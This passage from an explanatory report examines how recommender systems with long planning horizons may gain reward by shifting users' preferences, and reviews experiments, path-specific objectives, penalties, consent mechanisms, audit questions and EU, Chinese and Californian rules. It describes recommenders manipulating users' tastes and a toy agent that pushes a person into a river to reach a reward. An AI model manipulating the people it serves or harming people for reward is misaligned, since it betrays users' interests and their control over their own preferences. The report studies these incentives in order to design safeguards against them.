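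Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, so their experiment provides no evidence of such a gain. But each group had about 360 people or fewer, so the margin of error for time spent would be at least ±15%, by the same rough estimate as for Kuaishou's tests. That is far too wide to detect the gains platforms look for.

### Engagement and what people say they want

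An experiment can also show that a feed serves people poorly without showing that it has changed them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

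Milli and colleagues found that users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. The ranked tweets were also angrier and more hostile toward political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Earlier tests at Twitter showed that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political content, more engagement did not mean that people saw more of what they said they wanted.

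Milli and colleagues found a gap in satisfaction, but they measured each person's preferences only once, so they could not tell whether those preferences had shifted. The gap may even suggest that preferences had not fully adapted to the feed, since people who had come to want everything the ranking favored would not have objected to the political tweets it selected.

Even a strong preference for the ranked tweets would not have shown whether the ranking served people's tastes or changed them. The chronological tweets were not a neutral baseline either, because the ranking had probably influenced which accounts people followed.

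The researchers also built an alternative feed for each user, made up of the ten tweets the user most wanted to see out of roughly twenty they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Satisfying people's stated preferences may therefore not be good for public debate, and would not by itself prevent their existing views from hardening.

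### The missing test of horizons

These studies compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, slanted suggestions with balanced ones, or more exposure to hostile posts with less. None compares a myopic recommender with one trained on later rewards, so they can show that recommendations affect people, but not that training on later rewards increases the effect.

The X experiment is, if anything, evidence that a recommender doesn't need a long horizon to shift users' preferences. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter ranked tweets in April 2023 using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. If X was still using much the same approach that summer, the opinion shifts that Gauthier and colleagues measured came from a system that mainly predicted immediate responses. This would fit the theoretical result that a myopic recommender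 can change preferences without an incentive to do so.

Live tests of SlateQ on YouTube and of RecoMind compared longer horizons with shorter ones on real users, but the published results cover engagement and similar measures of behavior, not what users wanted before and after. A platform may have run an unpublished test that both compares horizons and measures what users want.

A test of whether a recommender's horizon shifts users' preferences would randomly assign people to two groups, whose recommenders differ only in their horizon. Researchers would survey both groups before the test, afterwards, and again once they share the same feed, asking each time what they want to see. The test would have to run for longer than the longer horizon, because a shift that takes a month to increase the recommender's reward can't appear in a two-week test.

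Switching between two personalized recommenders would probably have a smaller effect than switching between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Researchers need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the one on X. If lengthening the horizon had a tenth of that effect, they would need about 109,000 survey respondents in each group, which is feasible for a large platform but very expensive for anyone else.

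Independent researchers could start with a smaller, more controlled experiment. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a miniature social media platform for testing how different ways of choosing posts influence beliefs. Nearly 500 people first responded to short posts on political and social topics, which gave the researchers a record of how different groups reacted to each post. Researchers could use a similar site to compare two policies that differ only in their horizon, but participants would need to return for weeks for slow changes to be observed.

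## Limiting the incentive: objectives, user feedback and regulation

No published experiment shows how much a longer horizon adds to preference shifts in real users, so designers of safeguards must rely on theory, simulations and experience with existing feeds. They can change the recommender's reward, ask users which changes in themselves they want, or check the system more carefully before and after launch. Lawmakers in the European Union, China and California have also set rules for recommender design.

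### Shortening the horizon

A recommender that ignores distant rewards gains nothing from a slow change in the user. Item B, for example, earns 0.8 per step at first and 1.2 once the user has developed a taste for it, while item A always earns 1.0. If the change takes ten steps, a recommender with a discount factor γ of 0.9 chooses A.

A moderate horizon can keep some of the benefits of looking ahead. With γ at 0.9, a recommender would still choose the honest video over the misleading one, because users who felt cheated soon left the site. This works only when the harm appears sooner than the gains from changing users' tastes. A platform with a horizon of a few hours would not count the visits it loses when users become disillusioned weeks later.

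Short horizons also allow feedback loops. Even a myopic recommender would show item C, which earned 1.05 from the start and narrowed the user's tastes. Krueger and colleagues found that selecting the best-performing copies of a myopic program can also bring the incentive back.

Short horizons are already common, but platforms adopted them because models with short horizons are easier to train. The live tests of longer horizons give better evidence of what a platform would lose by shortening the horizon than of how much doing so would protect users.

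### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) keep the long horizon but remove the reward that comes from changing the user. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if designers can't easily write a good reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A user's preferences meet both conditions.

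In a simple diagram, two routes lead from a recommendation to later clicks:

recommendation → user visits more often → later clicks

recommendation → user's preferences change → later clicks

A path-specific objective counts the clicks gained through the first route and ignores those gained through the second. To calculate it, engineers simulate two things at once:

1. They choose a default, such as random recommendations or a policy they trust, and simulate how the user's preferences would develop under it.
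2. They simulate the new policy's recommendations, but work out the user's clicks from the preferences in step 1.
3. They train the policy to maximize the resulting return.

Over 30 steps without discounting, item B yields a total reward of 32 and item A yields 30, so an ordinary long-horizon recommender chooses B. If the user would not have developed a taste for B under the default, B's path-specific score is only 30 × 0.8 = 24. A then scores higher, as it would at any horizon. The default must not depend on the recommendation being scored, because the incentive to change the user's taste would then return.

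A system trained this way can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. In a small test, a program could reach an ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1 or by a short path for a reward of 10, but a person was standing on the short path. An ordinary program pushed the person into the river. The program with a path-specific objective took the long path, because its score was calculated as if the person would stay put. If the person had already fallen into the river by accident, it took the short path. In the same way, a recommender could recommend chess content to someone who had learned the game from a friend, but it would have no incentive to create that interest itself.

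#### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues then used the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, in which users become more interested in the topics they see. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because a service may reasonably earn loyalty by making good recommendations.

They tried three defaults. One kept users' original interests, another simulated random recommendations, and the last assumed that each user's favorite topic became slightly more appealing at every step. All three slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing how loyalty developed. Simulating random recommendations worked marginally better than the other two. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

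The experiment also helps explain why context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues proposed, had failed in this simulation. Moving recommenders between environments slowed their learning at first, which reduced the drift. But it eventually made them more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, which causes more drift.

Some drift remained with every method. Even random recommendations changed users' interests, because the simulation assumed that people always come to like what they see. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the side effects of ordinary recommendations are mostly harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues call "stability". They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and face influences from many directions. The later experiment on X, where a ranked feed moved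 opinions on current events within weeks, gives some reason to doubt this.

#### Why it is hard to use on a platform

No experiment can directly measure a path-specific effect over many steps. Researchers would have to observe how a user responds to a month of the new feed while having the preferences they would have developed without it. A simulator can calculate this, but the result depends on its assumptions about how preferences change.

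Engineers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If they treat all loyalty as legitimate, the system can still gain by building a habit that brings people back against their better judgment, but treating loyalty as delicate removes its reward for keeping people by serving them well. The published evidence for path-specific objectives comes from simulations, so their commercial cost is unknown.

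### Penalties and hard constraints

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues simulated a penalty on estimated preference shifts. It protected users' initial preferences well but substantially reduced engagement. Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty can also discourage shifts that are only side effects.

The penalty doesn't catch all of them, however. Item C suits the user's new tastes and their old ones equally well, so the penalty is zero even as the user loses interest in everything else. To detect this narrowing, engineers would also have to estimate the user's interest in items the system did not show.

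A hard constraint rules out certain recommendations regardless of how much reward they would bring. For example, a platform could limit any one topic to a third of the feed. If a user needs ten viewings to develop a taste for item B, the limit increases the time this takes from 10 steps to 30. Without discounting, developing that taste then increases total reward only over horizons longer than 60 steps, instead of 20.

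The table compares the items under each objective. Item A here stands for a feed with a normal mix of topics, which the limit does not affect. Item B takes ten viewings to change the user's taste.

| Objective | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement over 30 steps | Chosen (32 against 30 for A) | Chosen (31.5 against 30) |
| Immediate engagement | Rejected (0.8 against 1.0) | Chosen (1.05 against 1.0) |
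| Path-specific, with original tastes as the default | Rejected (24 against 30) | Chosen (31.5 against 30) |
| Engagement over 30 steps minus half the distance | Rejected (28 against 30) | Chosen (31.5 against 30) |
| Engagement over 30 steps, with the one-third limit | Rejected (28 against 30) | At most a third of the feed |

Platforms already use limits of this kind, such as Instagram's rule against showing one author twice in a row and Kuaishou's limit on viral content farms. But a limit helps only if it is strict enough and covers the right content. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the European Commission took the preliminary view in November 2026 that TikTok's measures to diversify its feed did not sufficiently reduce how often people saw similar videos.

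Engineers could in principle put a hard limit on preference shifts, but under the strict version in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, the only optimal policy was usually to do nothing.

All of these methods except the plain long-horizon objective also block some learning that users would welcome. They would reject item B even if it were a language course the user would be grateful for.

### Asking people which changes they endorse

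Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes in users' preferences from unwelcome ones, and that a recommender also needs to know users' meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise but wish they liked it.

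People also care how their preferences change. A user might be happy to become interested in politics by reading about it, but object if a system cultivated the same interest to get more clicks. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system ask users for consent before showing them content likely to change what they want. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. The system could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them accept or reject that description.

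Engineers could combine this idea with a penalty that applies only to shifts the user has not endorsed. Suppose a user wants to become keener on languages but not on outrage, and both kinds of content follow item B's numbers. Over 30 steps, the language course would score 32, an ordinary feed 30 and the outrage 28, so the recommender would offer the course and leave out the outrage.

Ashton and Franklin argue for their proposal but don't test it in an experiment. It also needs reliable forecasts of how a recommendation will change someone, which don't yet exist. Few people would answer a consent question for every short video, so a platform would have to ask about broader directions, such as whether the user wants to become more interested in fitness. But a user who agrees to more fitness videos may not expect them to lead to extreme dieting.

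A recommender could also change users' meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this risk but note that meta-preferences tend to be more stable than everyday preferences. The risk grows if endorsing a preference change removes a penalty, because the system can then increase its reward by persuading users to endorse the change. A platform could reduce this risk by recording users' aims before they see the new feed and not automatically reducing the penalty based on later answers, but users who really do change their minds would then have to wait for the system to adjust.

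#### Why a changed user's approval doesn't settle the matter

In a survey of 1,000 people about to join a new feed, 200 might say they would welcome a much stronger interest in prank videos. After a year, 800 might say they are glad to have that interest. Some of them may have discovered something they could not have appreciated beforehand. For others, the feed may have changed the standard by which they judge that interest. The second survey's results would look the same in both cases. Bob, for example, would probably approve of conspiracy theories once he believed them.

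Asking users only beforehand has the opposite problem. Someone who has never played chess knows little about what loving it would be like, and Diana, resting on her couch, would reject the reminders to exercise that she later welcomes. If the earlier answer always took priority, a recommender could never help people grow in ways they did not foresee.

A platform can learn more by asking users for their approval at several points. Approval carries more weight if people give it before the change, afterwards, and again after a month on a different feed, and less if it disappears when they stop using the original feed. Comparing randomly assigned groups would also show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

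Even with all of these checks, people would sometimes judge a change in their interests differently before and after it, and someone would have to decide which judgment counts. A cautious rule would let people explore unfamiliar interests but give the system no extra reward for creating them. Some changes that people would later have appreciated would not happen, but the system would no longer have a reason to pursue changes they had rejected.

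### Giving users' instructions more weight

Platforms already collect more direct feedback than clicks, such as the survey answers used for Google's satisfaction reward. Surveys are relatively cheap to run, but a reward based on present satisfaction can still give the system an incentive to change users' tastes, because a five-star rating counts as a success even when it comes from a user whose tastes the system has changed.

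A "not interested" button lets a user object to a particular kind of content, but its effect depends on the ranking formula. Suppose the formula gives a long view a weight of 1 and a press of the button a weight of −10. For someone who keeps watching weight-loss videos despite asking for fewer, the model might predict a 70% chance of a long view and a 5% chance of a press on the next one. That video scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A gardening video with a 15% chance of a long view and no chance of a press scores 0.15, so the weight-loss video still ranks first.

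Changing the button's weight to −12 would rank the gardening video first, but that video is much less likely to get a long view. This has a commercial cost, and many long views reflect genuine interest. A better design might treat a clear request as an instruction and exclude the topic for some time, regardless of what the model predicts. The user should be able to see and reverse the exclusion.

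The European Commission's preliminary findings suggest that such controls can be weak in practice. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the findings, TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit choice to see less of something.

Controls can also let people state aims, such as practicing Spanish or spending less time on the app. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, setting limits in advance helped people cut their use, but the design of a limit matters. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes the app's time-management tools as easy to dismiss and its parental controls as requiring time and skill from parents.

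An EU official put the share of TikTok users who choose its non-personalized feed at 0.2%, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report based on Politico's coverage. That would be about 340,000 people in the EU, where TikTok has 170 million users according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The share may be low because people like personalization, don't know about the option, or find the alternative dull. Whatever the reason, the non-personalized feed, as currently offered, directly protects very few people.

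### Checks before and after launch

A platform can use a model of its users to estimate how a new feed would shift their preferences before anyone sees it. So far the evidence for this method comes from simulated people, and the estimates in Carroll and colleagues' experiment made the more harmful policy look safer than it was. The test is therefore better for finding problems than for certifying that a recommender has none.

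Some platforms already run long holdouts. If these include surveys of what people want, they can detect effects that a simulation misses. However, the platform has to maintain an old system for months and persuade many people to answer the surveys.

Publishing a recommender's objective would help outsiders know what to test. X has released ranking code that shows which user responses its system predicts, but auditors also need to know how many hours or days ahead the system counts rewards and which measures decide whether a new version launches. The launch measures matter because selecting versions for retention can bring the incentive back. If companies worry that competitors and spammers would exploit the details, they could publish the time horizon and main goals and give the exact weights only to auditors bound by confidentiality rules.

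Outside researchers can test what a feed supplies without the platform's help. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026), Dittmer describes Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. Such tests don't show whether a real person's preferences change in response to the feed. To find that out, researchers have to assign feeds at random and survey users, which is easier with the platform's cooperation.

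An auditor could start with these questions:

| Question | Evidence to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What earns a reward? | Each term, its weight, and the evidence for any proxy | Nobody has compared the proxy with the real outcome since launch |
| How far ahead does the system look? | γ, the time between steps, and where a sequence ends | The company describes the horizon only as "long-term" |
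| How does the company choose between versions? | Launch measures, test lengths, and whether users stay with one version | Retention decides, and no measure covers what users want |
| Can the policy gain by changing tastes? | A copy retrained in simulation with preferences held fixed | The two copies make clearly different recommendations |
| Do real users' tastes move? | Surveys of randomly assigned groups before, after and months later | Answers move toward what the feed supplied |
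| Do people endorse the change? | Their answers from before the change as well as after | Approval appears only after the change |
| Do the controls work? | Matched test accounts, one of which keeps pressing "not interested" | Both accounts keep getting similar videos |

A warning sign is a reason to investigate further. For instance, people's tastes might move toward what the feed shows because it introduced them to something they value, and the answers about endorsement would help show whether that had happened.

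### European rules on recommender design

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have stricter duties. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess at least once a year how their design contributes to certain risks, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Under Article 38, they must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling.

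Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets regulators order a very large platform to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. It also gives approved researchers a way to get data for studying the risks. In October 2025, however, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta did not give researchers adequate access to data, as EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds* reports.

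#### The TikTok findings

The European Commission has issued two sets of preliminary findings that concern TikTok's recommender. On February 6, 2026, it objected to the app's addictive design, which it said included infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalized recommender. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

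The last of these signs is close to what a retention reward, such as the one in Kuaishou's RLUR, is meant to encourage. A regulator could therefore see an increase in visits as evidence of harm, while an engineer could see it as evidence of value. To judge which it is, they would need to know whether people wanted the extra visits.

On November 6, the European Commission addressed what it calls the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the repeated videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. It faults both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures to reduce it.

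This description fits a feedback loop and would apply to a recommender with any planning horizon. A myopic system that wrongly treats watching a video as a sign that the user wants more like it could produce the same stream of videos. The finding also concerns harm to well-being, which can occur without any change in users' preferences. According to Világgazdaság, officials focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there.

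The Commission suggests giving explicit preferences more weight, dropping viewing time as a signal, making controls easier to find and testing the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would probably weaken the loop, but it would also remove one of the most plentiful sources of information about what people enjoy. It would not by itself remove the incentive to shift preferences, because a long-horizon recommender rewarded only for likes could still earn more reward by making users fond of content that is easy to supply.

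TikTok rejects both sets of findings. In February it called them a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In November it said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented its architecture. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

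Neither case had led to a fine by November 24, 2026, when Infobae published *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios*. TikTok can examine the evidence, reply in writing and offer changes that the Commission might accept. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the provider up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover.

The slow pace is one of Dittmer's main criticisms. She argues that regulators should set binding design standards and make companies prove they comply, rather than having to show case by case that a platform's own risk assessment was inadequate.

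#### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Parliament and the EU's member states have not yet taken positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

Some members of the European Parliament object that the proposal leaves the burden on users. The Social Democratic group wants non-personalized recommendations to be the default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The default could matter a great deal if most people never change their settings. But a non-personalized feed can be less useful, and it would not necessarily remove the incentive, because a platform could train one policy to maximize everyone's later viewing without using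 any individual's history.

### China and California

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, come closer to addressing the incentive. Article 8 requires providers to review their models regularly and forbids models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Article 17 requires providers to offer either an option that does not target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and to let users choose or delete the personal tags that the system uses.

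The ban applies whether addiction results from planning over months or from predicting the next click, which makes it broader than a limit on planning horizons. But it sets no threshold for addiction and requires no particular test, so an engineer can't calculate from the text when a recommender has broken it. It also doesn't clearly cover a change in tastes that involves no compulsive use.

California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed." The term covers feeds that select or rank users' posts based on information associated with the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts from creators the user has specifically asked to see. Until January 1, 2027, the requirement applies only if the platform knows that the user is a minor. From that date, the platform needs consent unless it has reasonably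 determined that the user is not a minor.

Companies have challenged the law on free-speech grounds. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the main restrictions on feeds but blocked a separate requirement about displaying like counts. The feed restrictions remove much of the personalization for the minors they cover, including recommendations those minors would value. They apply equally to myopic recommenders and those that optimize over months, and they do not require platforms to change adults' feeds.

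None of these laws sets a maximum horizon or explicitly requires a platform to publish the horizon it uses. Under the Digital Services Act, a regulator could ask for the horizon when it investigates an algorithm, and a platform could include it in a risk assessment. But a company could probably describe its main parameters to users, including watch time and likes, without saying whether it counts them for one video or over the next three months.
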